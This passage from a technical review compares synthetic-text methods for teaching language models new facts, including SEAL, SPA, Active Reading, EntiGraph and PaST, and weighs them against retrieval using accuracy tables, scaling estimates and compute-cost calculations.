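where C is a passage, τ is the set of questions about it, s is a list that the generator writes, and r is the reward. Standard training can't follow the gradient of r, because r comes from training and testing a separate copy of the model. The researchers therefore treat each reward as a fixed number, 1 for the best list and 0 for the others, so that only the best lists count. For N passages with M lists each, this gives

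$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(b_i\mid C_i)$$

where bᵢ is the best list for passage Cᵢ. This amounts to ordinary next-token training on the best lists. The researchers also tried two more elaborate reinforcement-learning algorithms, but found the training unstable.

The procedure takes a lot of computing. Each round involves 750 short training runs (50 passages, five lists, three repeats), and the researchers estimate that evaluating one list takes 30 to 45 seconds. If every run takes that long, a round needs six to nine hours on one processor. The training passages must also come with questions and answers, which a firm's internal documents usually lack. Once trained, the generator can rewrite new passages without questions, as it did in the test.

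The researchers ran two rounds and tested on passages outside the training set. They trained a separate adapter for each passage in the single-passage test, and one model on 200 passages together in the other.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications, before reward training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
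| Passage and implications from SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Reward training clearly improved the generator in the single-passage test. Its lead over GPT-4.1 in that test is only 0.7 points, or about seven of the 974 questions, which could easily be chance. For 200 passages, later work cites higher scores from the SEAL study, presumably from a revised version, of 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's text. So it is doubtful that SEAL's generator writes better training text than GPT-4.1.

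Part of SEAL's gain may come from longer lists. Reward training made the lists more detailed, and asking the generator for longer lists without this training also raised accuracy. But reward training added a similar gain even when the prompt already asked for longer lists, so it must also have taught the generator something besides length.

### Letting the model write the prompt

SEAL's generator learns how to follow a prompt, but people still write the prompt. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write its own instructions for making training text and choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. They rewarded instructions that led to better answers. One version also gave the model an archive of the best and worst instructions so far, which began with four written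 by people. The table shows accuracy on 200 SQuAD passages, with the model trained on each passage separately.

| Source of the instructions | At the start | Best round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: list implications | 20.3% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| People: rewrite the passage in several ways | 50.3% | 50.3% | 40.7% |
| Model, without an archive | 26.3% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Model, with an archive | 4.4% | 45.1% | 36.5% |

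The best result came from a plain human-written request for rewrites, before any reward training. Without an archive, the model settled on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, which are poor ways to teach the dates and names that SQuAD asks about. With the archive, it chose paraphrases in several formats followed by implications, which essentially combined the two best human prompts it had seen. The score of 4.4% came from a learning rate that was far too high.

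The model also tried a narrower range of instructions in later rounds. In each round, it wrote five instructions for the training passages, and Cheong and colleagues measured how similar their wording was, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it.

This is only weak evidence against model-chosen strategies in general. Cheong and colleagues left the original passage out of the training text, and they kept SEAL's training settings, which suited a different model. Accuracy fell with each round even with the human-written request for rewrites, so the reward training itself may have caused the drop. They also used a single instruction for all 200 test passages. Active Reading uses many strategies for every document, so one bad strategy probably does much less harm.

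### Transferring the ability to answer

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, a different group from the developers of SPA, leave the training text as it is and try to improve the model's recall of stored facts. Their method, PaST (Parametric Skill Transfer), has four steps:

1. Train a model on a set of source documents, which gives the weights θ_S^sft.
2. Use reinforcement learning to improve its closed-book answers about those documents, which gives θ_S^rl.
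3. Subtract the two sets of weights to get the "skill vector", v = θ_S^rl − θ_S^sft.
4. Train the original model on the new documents, which gives θ_T^sft, and add the vector:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_T^{\text{sft}} + \lambda v$$

The researchers set λ to 1 throughout. The new documents need no questions or reinforcement learning. To keep the vector from depending on one set of facts, they repeated the first three steps with other source documents, starting the second round of reinforcement learning with the first vector already added. Tang and colleagues, the SPA group, describe PaST as a change to the generator, but PaST adds the vector to the target model.

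On single SQuAD passages, adding the vector raised accuracy from 39.7% to 56.9%, compared with 47.0% for SEAL. The model trained on the same kind of self-written implications with and without the vector, so it must have had many facts that it couldn't use without it. With 200 passages, the vector raised accuracy from 50.6% to 58.7%, about the same as SEAL (58.2%) and training on GPT-4.1's text (59.4%). With 2,067 passages, PaST and GPT-4.1's text both reached 49.2%, and SEAL reached 46.4%. The benefit of the vector therefore shrinks as the collection grows. Better text and better recall may also complement each other, but these results don't include a test of SEAL's text with the skill vector.

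The method also raised accuracy on long documents, which averaged more than 21,000 tokens, from 30.1% to 38.1%. In a smaller test on ten of these documents, accuracy was 32.9% without the vector, 36.5% when the researchers added it before training on the documents, and 44.6% when they added it afterwards. Reinforcement learning on the new documents themselves reached 46.2%, but took 91 minutes per document on eight A100 processors.

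Tang, Wang and Zhang argue that the transfer works because learning facts and learning skills change the weights in nearly unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between the changes from document training and from reinforcement learning was close to zero, while two separate rounds of document training produced clearly similar changes. The near-zero similarity would be weak evidence without this comparison, because two unrelated vectors with millions of entries usually have a similarity near zero. All of these experiments used versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

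### Seven prompts for every document

SPA (Scaling Prompt-engineered Augmentation) uses seven prompts that Tang and colleagues wrote based on research into how people learn. It needs neither rewards nor a separate planning stage. The generator runs each prompt repeatedly on every document until all seven have produced about the same amount of text. The prompts for base models forbid facts that the document doesn't mention.

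To see what each prompt contributes, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 22 million tokens from one prompt at a time and tested it on the SQuAD subset.

| Prompt | What the generator writes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Implications | Statements that follow from the text | 85.5% |
| Critical thinking | Questions and answers that require analysis | 84.7% |
| Discussion | A conversation between two readers | 84.3% |
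| Teacher | An explanation in a teacher's style | 83.7% |
| Case study | A formal case study | 83.6% |
| Mind map | An outline of concepts and their relations | 81.9% |
| Key concepts | Explanations of the main concepts | 79.0% |
| All seven | Equal amounts of each | 87.7% |

The full set of seven prompts beat each prompt used alone by 2.2 to 8.7 points. But the implications and critical-thinking prompts together scored 88.2% on SQuAD with the same amount of text, so all seven aren't needed for that benchmark. That pair combines statements with questions, like the mixtures that worked well in other studies. Removing prompts one by one made accuracy fall, rise and fall again by up to three points, which suggests that small differences between sets are unreliable. On QuALITY, the pair scored 51.5% and the full set 52.3%.

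The critical-thinking prompt forbids simple recall questions, yet it worked well on SQuAD, where most answers are short phrases from the passage. The practice questions evidently don't have to closely resemble the test questions.

### Comparing the methods with equal amounts of text

Tang and colleagues then compared SPA with other methods, using the same number of training tokens for every method on a given test.

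| | SQuAD subset | QuALITY | MultiHop-RAG | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
| Training tokens | 120 million | 455 million | 15 million | 15 million |
| SPA | 91.3% | 57.0% | 86.6% | 88.4% |
| Active Reading | 90.3% | 51.8% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.2% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| SEAL | 74.2% | – | – | – |
| Synthetic QA | 89.6% | 52.3% | – | – |
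| Paraphrases | 86.9% | – | – | – |

SPA scored highest in every column, but several leads are small. It answered ten more of the 974 SQuAD questions correctly than Active Reading did. On QuALITY, it led EntiGraph by 0.8 points, though GPT-4 Turbo generated EntiGraph's text, while SPA and Active Reading used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

The difference in generators probably favours EntiGraph. When Tang and colleagues wrote synthetic QA for QuALITY with both generators, training on 27 million tokens from GPT-4 Turbo led to 53.0% accuracy, and training on the same amount from gpt-oss-120b led to 47.5%. SPA's lead might therefore be larger if both methods used the same generator. They did use the same one on MultiHop-RAG, where SPA led EntiGraph by 1.2 points with Qwen and 4.1 with Llama.

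SPA's lead over Active Reading on QuALITY is harder to dismiss, because it is more than five points with the same generator. To investigate it, Tang and colleagues chose five articles and trained a separate model on the text from each strategy or prompt. SPA's prompts had higher average accuracy on all five articles. Many of the strategies the generator proposed barely improved the trained model's score or lowered it. An article has only about 17 questions on average, so the result for any single strategy is very uncertain. Still, the overall pattern suggests that a generator often proposes sensible-sounding study methods that teach the model little.

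Han and colleagues got a different ranking. They used the same 70-billion-parameter generator for paraphrases, EntiGraph and Active Reading, and Active Reading gave the best accuracy on QuALITY for a given amount of text. They didn't test SPA. Their target model was instruction-tuned, unlike the one in the SPA comparison, and their generator was different too. The ranking of EntiGraph and Active Reading therefore seems to depend on the generator or the target model, but it isn't clear which.

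### Why SEAL falls behind

The results in the SQuAD column come from conditions far outside those SEAL was designed for. Its researchers used five outputs per passage, whereas the comparison used up to 3,200. With five, SEAL scored 58.2%, ahead of both SPA and Active Reading. With 27, it scored 70.7%, but SPA had overtaken it by then. With 3,200, it reached only 74.2%. SEAL may still be the best of the three for training on very little text.

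Tang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of variety. They measured how much a compression program could shrink the texts written about the same passage. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a higher compression ratio means less variety. They also compressed the sequence of parts of speech, such as noun and verb, to detect repeated sentence structures.

| Method | Compression ratio, words | Compression ratio, word types | SQuAD accuracy, 120 million tokens |
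|---|---|---|---|
| Active Reading | 4.2 | 5.9 | 90.3% |
| SPA | 4.4 | 6.0 | 91.3% |
| Paraphrases | 5.1 | 7.0 | 86.9% |
| Synthetic QA | 9.0 | 9.8 | 89.6% |
| SEAL | 19.2 | 21.2 | 74.2% |

SEAL's output was by far the most repetitive. It also did worst on two other measures, which count shared phrases and word sequences. The measurements cover only five passages and include no implications from a generator without reward training, so they can't show whether the reward made the text repetitive or whether lists of implications are always repetitive.

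Reward training helps when the generator writes five lists per passage, but it seems to do harm when the generator writes thousands. SPA's implications prompt, used alone and without reward training, led to 85.5% accuracy with 22 million tokens, while SEAL reached 74.2% with more than five times as much text. The two prompts are worded almost identically, though SPA's also includes the passage's title, and both studies used Qwen2.5-7B as the generator.

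A likely reason is that SEAL scores each list separately, so making a second list different from the first does not increase the reward. If one style scores best, training makes that style more common. Scoring a whole set of lists together might encourage variety, since a repeated list would add little to the score.

Active Reading and SPA were equally varied on SQuAD, and their scores there were nearly equal. However, synthetic QA's lead over paraphrases shows that variety doesn't fully explain the scores.

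### Giving each rewrite a question

Han and colleagues noticed that Active Reading texts differ in style but often cover the same topics, because the prompt doesn't specify what to focus on. EntiGraph has the opposite problem, with varied topics in a uniform style. Their method, Focal Rewriting, adds a question to the second Active Reading prompt and tells the generator to focus on that question when applying its strategy. The generator still chooses how to study the document, but the question determines which part it studies. The questions come from the synthetic QA that a model has already written about the document.

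For the invented document, the strategy of going through the facts backwards might be paired with the question "What does Hedda Quill's company make?" The generator could then write "Lighthouse lenses are the product of Tarnholm Optics, which Hedda Quill founded." If the question were about the headquarters, the same strategy would produce a rewrite focused on Velmouth.

Han and colleagues measured variety in wording by the share of four-token sequences that occur only once, and variety in meaning with the Vendi score. To calculate the Vendi score of n texts, they turn each text into an embedding and compute the similarity of every pair. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix divided by n, the score is

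$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

This works like a count of distinct texts. It equals 1 if all n texts are identical and n if they have nothing in common. Focal Rewriting raised both measures for every amount of text tested.

Focal Rewriting also raised accuracy, but only above about 175 million tokens in the mixture of half synthetic QA and half Active Reading documents. At 700 million tokens, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 68.2% on QuALITY with Focal Rewriting and 67.0% without it. Han and colleagues made this direct comparison only on QuALITY, and only in a mixture that already contained question-and-answer pairs about the same stories. The questions might matter more when a model trains on documents alone, since they would be its only guide to what a reader could ask.

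## How much synthetic text is needed, and does a stronger generator help?

In the QuALITY experiments, Focal Rewriting raised accuracy only once the synthetic corpus was about 100 times as long as the source, so the best method can depend on how much text the generator writes. More text usually helps, but each gain takes far more text than the last. The evidence on whether a stronger generator helps is mixed.

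### How far researchers expand a corpus

| Source corpus | Source tokens | Synthetic tokens | Expansion | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD subset | about 30,000 | 120 million | 4,000 times | Tang and colleagues |
| QuALITY | about 1.75 million | 700 million | 400 times | Han and colleagues |
| QuALITY | 1.3 million | 455 million | 350 times | Yang and colleagues |
| MultiHop-RAG | about 1.2 million | 15 million | 12 times | Tang and colleagues |

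Han and colleagues count more tokens in the QuALITY articles than Yang and colleagues do. By the lower count, Han and colleagues' expansion would be about 540-fold.

These are the amounts researchers tried, and they don't establish how much text a model needs. On the SQuAD passages, SPA reached 87.7% with 22 million tokens, and using more than five times as much text added only 3.6 points. On MultiHop-RAG, Tang and colleagues stopped at 15 million tokens because SPA was already clearly ahead, so accuracy might have kept rising with more text. The factor of 4,000 also looks less extreme per document, since it amounts to 600,000 tokens for each short SQuAD passage, compared with 1.7 million for each QuALITY article.

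Simple rephrasing levels off much earlier when the goal is to predict web text in general. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained models with 300 million weights from scratch on 200 million tokens of web pages plus rephrased versions. The loss on unseen pages fell from 3.55 to 3.41 and seemed to level off at 32 rephrases per page, about 18 times the source length. Joining all the rephrases of a page into one long text, with the original at the end, worked better than shuffling them among other pages, largely because the model could then train for about five times as many steps before it overfitted. They didn't test recall of facts, so it is unclear whether joining rewrites would help with knowledge injection.

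### What each doubling buys

With EntiGraph and with the mixture of questions and prose, growth was log-linear: each doubling of the text added about the same number of points. Two of SPA's scores on QuALITY, both with gpt-oss-120b as the generator, show what this means in practice. Accuracy was 52.26% with 27 million tokens and 57.03% with 455 million, so the gain per doubling was

$$\frac{57.03 - 52.26}{\log_2(455/27)} = \frac{4.77}{4.07} \approx 1.2$$

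The table follows the line through these two scores. The last row goes beyond the measurements.

| Synthetic tokens | Accuracy on the line | Extra tokens for this step | Points per 100 million extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 million | 52.3% | – | – |
| 54 million | 53.4% | 27 million | 4.3 |
| 108 million | 54.6% | 54 million | 2.2 |
| 216 million | 55.8% | 108 million | 1.1 |
| 432 million | 56.9% | 216 million | 0.5 |
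| 864 million | 58.1% | 432 million | 0.3 |

Each doubling requires as much new text as all the previous steps together. A gain of 1.2 points may also make no visible difference, because it is within the variation between training runs. When Tang and colleagues trained a model on the published EntiGraph corpus with the original code, it scored 54.5%, compared with the 56.2% that Yang and colleagues had reported. When Tang and colleagues used their own code, the score was 55.6%.

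Better prompts can raise the score as much as doubling the amount of synthetic text several times. With synthetic QA from gpt-oss-120b, the score rose from 47.5% to 52.3% over the same range, also about 1.2 points per doubling. Matching the score that SPA reached with 27 million tokens took 455 million tokens of this QA.

A straight line of this kind can't continue forever, because scores can't exceed 100%. At 1.2 points per doubling, SPA would need about 37 more doublings to reach 100% on QuALITY, which would take roughly three million times the 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain a model like Llama 3. The line also fails near zero tokens, because the logarithm falls without limit while a model trained on no synthetic text still has its original score.

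Gains should slow well before accuracy reaches 100%, because some questions have wrong reference answers, some need reasoning that the model can't do, and some ask about details that the generator never mentioned. SPA's 91.3% on the SQuAD passages almost equals the 91.4% that the untrained model reaches with the passage in its prompt, so there is probably little left to gain. A method's accuracy can also level off far below that limit. SEAL gained about five points per doubling between five and 27 outputs per passage, but only about half a point per doubling between 27 and 3,200.

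### Larger target models need less text

Han and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on their mixture of synthetic QA and Focal Rewriting documents about QuALITY. They fitted a log-linear curve to each model's scores to calculate how much synthetic text it would need to match retrieval. The 1.7-billion-parameter model would need 813 times as many tokens as the source, the 4-billion model 177 times, the 8-billion model 142 times and the 14-billion model 102 times.

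The order is plausible, but the numbers are extrapolations. The largest runs used 88 million tokens, about 50 times the source, and the estimate for the smallest model is about 16 times larger than that. A small error in the slope of its curve would greatly change the result.

Han and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to store knowledge. But capacity seems unlikely to be the explanation for this corpus, since even the smallest model has nearly a thousand weights for every source token. The smallest model may instead learn less from each example. Kim and colleagues also found that synthetic text from the same generator reduced loss more when the target model was five times as large.

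### Does a stronger generator help?

Han and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 88 million tokens of synthetic text generated by either Llama 3.1 8B or 70B. The larger generator raised accuracy on QuALITY by an average of 4.5 points for the three kinds of prose, but by only 0.1 points for synthetic QA. Active Reading gained the most. The larger generator also helped when they mixed its documents with questions.

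The 8B model wrote the questions in all experiments, according to the paper's appendix, and this may explain the synthetic QA result. The 70B model apparently wrote only the explained answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether a stronger model would write better questions.

Tang and colleagues' results suggest that it might. They trained Llama 3 8B on 27 million tokens about QuALITY from different generators:

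| Generator | Synthetic QA | SPA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 51.3% | 55.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.5% | 52.3% |

Here the choice of generator changed the score for synthetic QA by up to 5.5 points. Switching the prompts from synthetic QA to SPA mattered about as much, adding 4.8 points with gpt-oss-120b and 4.2 with GPT-4o.

Lin and colleagues found the opposite on SimpleWikiQA. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.3% after training on Active Reading texts from an 8B generator and 62.3% with texts from a 70B generator. They suggest that a model learns better from text close to its own knowledge and level of understanding, and perhaps best from text it wrote itself. Their results for a 70B model fit this idea, since it scored 77.1% with text from the 70B generator and 71.5% with text from the 8B one. But the 70B model's figures need checking, because its score before training is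 listed as 75.8%, which is hard to believe when the much larger Llama 3.1 405B scored 17.1% on the full SimpleQA.

The difference between the test sets may explain part of the conflict. A small generator can restate a date from a Wikipedia page about as well as a large one, but it may misunderstand a character's motives in a long story. The studies also used different amounts of text and different versions of the target model. Rephrasing for pretraining mostly changes the style of web pages, and Han and colleagues cite a study in which a generator with one billion weights was good enough for this. A large generator therefore seems most useful when the documents are hard to understand.

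### Adding documents makes recall harder

The SimpleWikiQA experiments used only the Wikipedia pages that the test questions were based on, about 0.1% of all pages. Lin and colleagues then added Active Reading texts on other pages, using either four or 16 times as many pages as in the original set. Recall of facts from the original pages fell substantially, even though the larger collection still covered less than 2% of Wikipedia. PaST's score on SQuAD also fell as its document collection grew.

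To reverse the drop, Lin and colleagues raised the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. They suspected that small updates kept the model from reorganising its weights to make room for so many facts. The higher rate damaged existing abilities, so they also added more general text.

To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of text:

- Active Reading texts about the pages behind the test questions
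- Active Reading texts about Wikipedia in general
- ordinary pretraining text, in the same amount as the general Wikipedia texts

Every run included 5,000 steps on the test pages. The researchers varied only the amount of other text, so the test pages made up 80% of the shortest run (26 billion tokens) and 2.5% of the longest (839 billion tokens).

When test pages made up a large share of the training data, the model did poorly on both SimpleWikiQA and NaturalQuestions, a set of more ordinary questions used to check its earlier knowledge. Both scores recovered as the share fell. The SimpleWikiQA score returned to the level of the original low-rate training, although the model had no extra training on the test pages.

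Its mistakes along the way were often plausible. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the model from the 40% run named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in another year according to the same page. The model had evidently learned something from the page but mixed up the entries. Lin and colleagues conclude that loss of general abilities can't fully explain the poor scores.

The experiment doesn't show why the additional text helped. The longest run had 32 times as many steps as the shortest, with more Wikipedia and more general text. Other Wikipedia pages may repeat some of the tested facts. A run with extra pretraining text but no extra Wikipedia would separate these explanations.

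### WikiExpert

Lin and colleagues then applied Active Reading to about six million Wikipedia articles and generated one trillion tokens, or roughly 167,000 per article. They mixed these with one trillion tokens of pretraining text and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the mixture for four passes to produce WikiExpert-8B. That comes to eight trillion tokens, more than half of a full pretraining run for such a model. They did not give extra weight to the pages SimpleQA draws on.

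| Model | SimpleQA | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 24.9% | 40.0% | 82.9% |
| WikiExpert-8B | 23.5% | 31.2% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17.1% | 41.5% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2 236B | 10.2% | 38.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.1% | 33.2% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 29.0% | 64.3% |

WikiExpert beat a model about 50 times its size on the obscure facts in SimpleQA and came close to DeepSeek-V3. It gained much less on the two sets of more common facts, where all the larger models still scored higher. The larger models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how WikiExpert compares with the best models of late 2026.

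WikiExpert's 23.5% is also far below the 66.3% that the same method achieved when the model studied only the relevant pages. The tests differ slightly, because about a fifth of SimpleQA's questions have no Wikipedia page among their references. But even if all of WikiExpert's correct answers were to questions that do have one, it would have answered only 29% of those correctly.

The gap is probably due in part to having less synthetic text per article. WikiExpert was trained on about 670,000 synthetic tokens per article, compared with very roughly 1.6 million in the smaller experiment. The rest may come from interference between documents or from the limited capacity of eight billion weights.

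Large amounts of text still seem to matter at this scale. Wang and colleagues trained a different 7B model on 20 billion tokens from a similar number of articles, and its SimpleQA score rose by only two points.

### Replay data and learning rates

Replay works by including general text in the training loss. If an update makes the model worse at predicting such text, later batches push the weights back. The studies use very different amounts:

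| Experiment | Share of general text | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, QuALITY | 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Lin and colleagues, SimpleWikiQA | 10% | 10⁻⁵ |
| Lin and colleagues, growing collection | 10% to 49% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lin and colleagues, WikiExpert | 50% | – |
| Tang and colleagues, QuALITY | None | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tang and colleagues, SQuAD, largest runs | None | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

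Yang and colleagues also used 10% replay for EntiGraph. Tang and colleagues left out replay so that differences in score would reflect only the synthetic text, though this somewhat weakened the model's general abilities.

Replay may not help recall at all when the collection is small and the learning rate is low. Lin and colleagues found that removing it raised accuracy on SimpleWikiQA by a couple of points, and they didn't consider it strictly necessary at that scale. It became important when they raised the learning rate, so it makes sense to choose the replay share and the learning rate together. A 10% share that works for a few hundred documents may be too low for millions.

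### What one corpus costs

Han and colleagues estimate the computation for generating and training on D tokens as

$$C \approx 2MD + 6ND$$

where M is the number of weights in the generator and N the number in the target model. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. For their largest run, with a 70B generator, an 8B target model and 700 million tokens, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. About three quarters of that goes into writing the text. At an H100 processor's peak speed, the whole job would take 18.5 hours.

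That is a minimum, because the formula leaves out reading the source document for each request, counts only one of the two training passes through the synthetic text, and assumes that processors run at peak speed, which they rarely do. The EntiGraph training run took 328 processor-hours (41 hours on eight H100s), while the same formula gives about six for its two passes. That run was probably inefficient, so a well-tuned one should fall between the two figures.

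The formula also helps in choosing a target model. The table applies it to the fitted estimates of how much text each Qwen3 model needs to match retrieval. The results are in units of 10¹⁹ operations.

| Target model | Expansion needed | Training only | Writing and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 102 times | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 8B | 142 times | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| 4B | 177 times | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| 1.7B | 813 times | 1.5 | 21.4 |

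The 4B model is the cheapest to train, but the 14B model is the cheapest when the cost of generating the text is included, because it needs less text from the expensive generator. The smallest model saves money only once people start using it.

With a commercial generator, the input can cost more in total than the output. At OpenAI's 2024 list prices for GPT-4 Turbo, which were $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, generating the 455 million EntiGraph tokens would have cost about $14,000. If each request included a 5,000-token article and produced 1,000 tokens, the input would have added about $23,000, for a total of $37,000, or $140 per article. The output length is an assumption, and shorter outputs would raise the cost.

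Tang and colleagues put the price of gpt-oss-120b at about a fiftieth of GPT-4 Turbo's, which would reduce the estimate to roughly $700. The cheaper model's text is less effective, but using more of it can nearly make up the difference. In their tests of synthetic QA, training on 455 million tokens from gpt-oss-120b gave 52.3% accuracy, close to the 53.0% from 27 million tokens by GPT-4 Turbo. At those prices, the larger corpus costs about a third as much to generate but takes 17 times as much computation to train on.

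## How close does this come to having the document at hand?

EntiGraph raised Llama 3 8B's closed-book score on QuALITY to 56.2%, but that figure says little without knowing how well the model does when it can read the articles. The recovery ratio compares the gain from training with the gain from supplying the text:

$$R = \frac{c_1 - c_0}{o - c_0}$$

Here c₀ is the closed-book score before training, c₁ is the closed-book score after it, and o is the untrained model's open-book score. R is 0 if training added nothing and 100% if it helped as much as supplying the text did. Llama 3 8B scored 39.5% before training and 60.4% with retrieval, a difference of 20.9 points. EntiGraph training raised the closed-book score by 16.7 points, so R is 16.7/20.9, or 80%.

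| Method and test | Before training | After training | Open-book | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, QuALITY (Yang and colleagues) | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% | 80% |
| SPA, SQuAD subset (Tang and colleagues) | 31.3% | 91.3% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Active Reading, SimpleWikiQA (Lin and colleagues) | 7.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% | 101% |
| Active Reading, FinanceBench, finding information (Lin and colleagues) | 3.9% | 66.2% | 84.7% | 77% |
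| Active Reading, FinanceBench, all questions (Lin and colleagues) | 6.0% | 26.8% | 44.4% | 54% |

The open-book scores come from different set-ups. Yang and colleagues used a search system to pick excerpts, while the other two groups put the right passage or document in the prompt.

R depends heavily on the rewriting method. On SimpleWikiQA, it is 15% for repeating the original pages, 31% for paraphrases and 69% for synthetic QA. Active Reading reaches 101% with a prompt that names the kind of test, and 96% with the general version.

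### Why questions with calculations lag behind

The two FinanceBench rows use the same filings and training, so the drop in R from 77% to 54% must come from the questions. Because the full set includes the information-finding questions, R for the remaining questions must be below 54%. If information-finding questions make up between 24% and 28% of the set, the scores imply that the trained model answered about 12% to 14% of the others correctly, compared with about 30% for the untrained model with the filing in its prompt. R for these questions would then be 20% to 30%.

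One reason is that a calculation needs several exact figures. To say whether a company's profit margin rose, a model needs the profit and revenue for both years. If it gets each figure right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n right with probability pⁿ. The table uses each of the two scores for finding information as p.

| Figures needed | Recalled from the weights (p = 0.66) | Read from the filing (p = 0.85) |
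|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 85% |
| 2 | 44% | 72% |
| 4 | 19% | 52% |

On a question that needs four figures, the trained model would be right little more than a third as often as the reader, even if both calculated perfectly. Real errors probably cluster in particular filings, which would make the drop less steep.

The questions are difficult even with the document at hand. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered only 57.4% of all the questions correctly with the right filing in its prompt. The trained model also has to recall the figures before calculating with them, and Lin and colleagues conclude that having the document in the prompt still works better when a question requires additional reasoning.

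### From losing to retrieval to matching it

Early comparisons favoured retrieval. In 2023, Ovadia and colleagues tested models on recent news. Mistral 7B scored 58.8% after training on ten paraphrases of each chunk, and 87.5% with retrieval and no training. R, the share of retrieval's accuracy gain that training achieved, was 27% for Mistral, 26% for Orca 2 and 17% for Llama 2. They concluded that retrieval was the more reliable choice.

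Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, reached the same conclusion with twelve models of 80 million to 11 billion weights. They trained low-rank adapters on synthetic QA about the summaries of Wikipedia pages, and compared this with putting the right summary in the prompt. On PopQA, Mistral 7B's score rose from 21.5% to 30.7% with training and to 80.3% with the summary. R was therefore 16%, the highest of the twelve models on that test. Mistral still reached 60.1% with a real search system, which ranked the right summary first for only 59% of the questions.

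Both studies used far less varied text than later ones. Ten paraphrases of a chunk, or one set of short questions and answers, are a small fraction of what EntiGraph or SPA generates for each document. The early results therefore show that small synthetic corpora perform worse than retrieval, but they don't show what large ones can do.

Han and colleagues compared training on their mixture of synthetic QA and Focal Rewriting documents with retrieval. In the retrieval setup, one model fetched the 128 chunks closest to the question, a second reranked them, and the target model, which had not been trained on the mixture, read the top eight.

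| Test set | Model | Retrieval only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training alone beat retrieval in five of the six settings, and its average relative gain across all six was 2.6%. But several of the differences are small. FinanceBench has only 150 questions here, so Llama's lead amounts to about seven questions and Qwen's deficit to five. Llama's lead on LongHealth is also about five questions, out of 400. Averaging over eight responses per question makes the scores steadier, but a different set of questions could still reverse these small differences. Llama's lead on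 QuALITY is more secure because it amounts to more than 130 of 4,609 questions.

Combining training with retrieval did best in every setting, with an average relative gain of 9.1% over retrieval alone. The largest gains were on patient records. Yang and colleagues found a smaller benefit on QuALITY, where, with retrieval, the model trained on EntiGraph text scored 62.6% and the model without that training scored 60.4%.

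Training may help here because excerpts leave things out. In the EntiGraph experiment, the best eight chunks included one from the right article for 99.6% of the questions, but that chunk did not necessarily contain the answer. A model trained on the whole document can supply some of what is missing. Part of the gain that Han and colleagues report may instead come from training on answers with explanations, which the comparison model did not get. They could check this by training the comparison model on synthetic QA about unrelated documents before giving it retrieved excerpts.

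Combining training with retrieval doesn't always help. In the 2023 news test, training on paraphrases lowered Mistral's score with retrieval from 87.5% to 83.0%. Soudani and colleagues saw a much larger drop when they trained all the weights of StableLM2, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Its closed-book score on PopQA rose from 17.0% to 25.7%, but its score with the right summary in the prompt fell from 76.1% to 32.5%. When they trained a low-rank adapter instead, the score with the summary rose from 76.1% to 82.1%. Training can evidently weaken a model's ability to use a text in its prompt, so anyone who plans to combine the two methods should test them together.

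### A weak reader sets a low bar

A recovery ratio near 100% can mean that the trained model recalls the documents well or that the untrained model answers poorly even with them in its prompt. The second explanation accounts for much of the result on SimpleWikiQA. Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, got a third of the questions wrong with the right Wikipedia pages in its prompt, while Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 90.6% correctly with the same pages.

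If o is the score of a stronger reader, the ratios fall:

| Method and test | Stronger reader | Its open-book score | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, QuALITY | GPT-4 with the full article | 86.1% | 36% |
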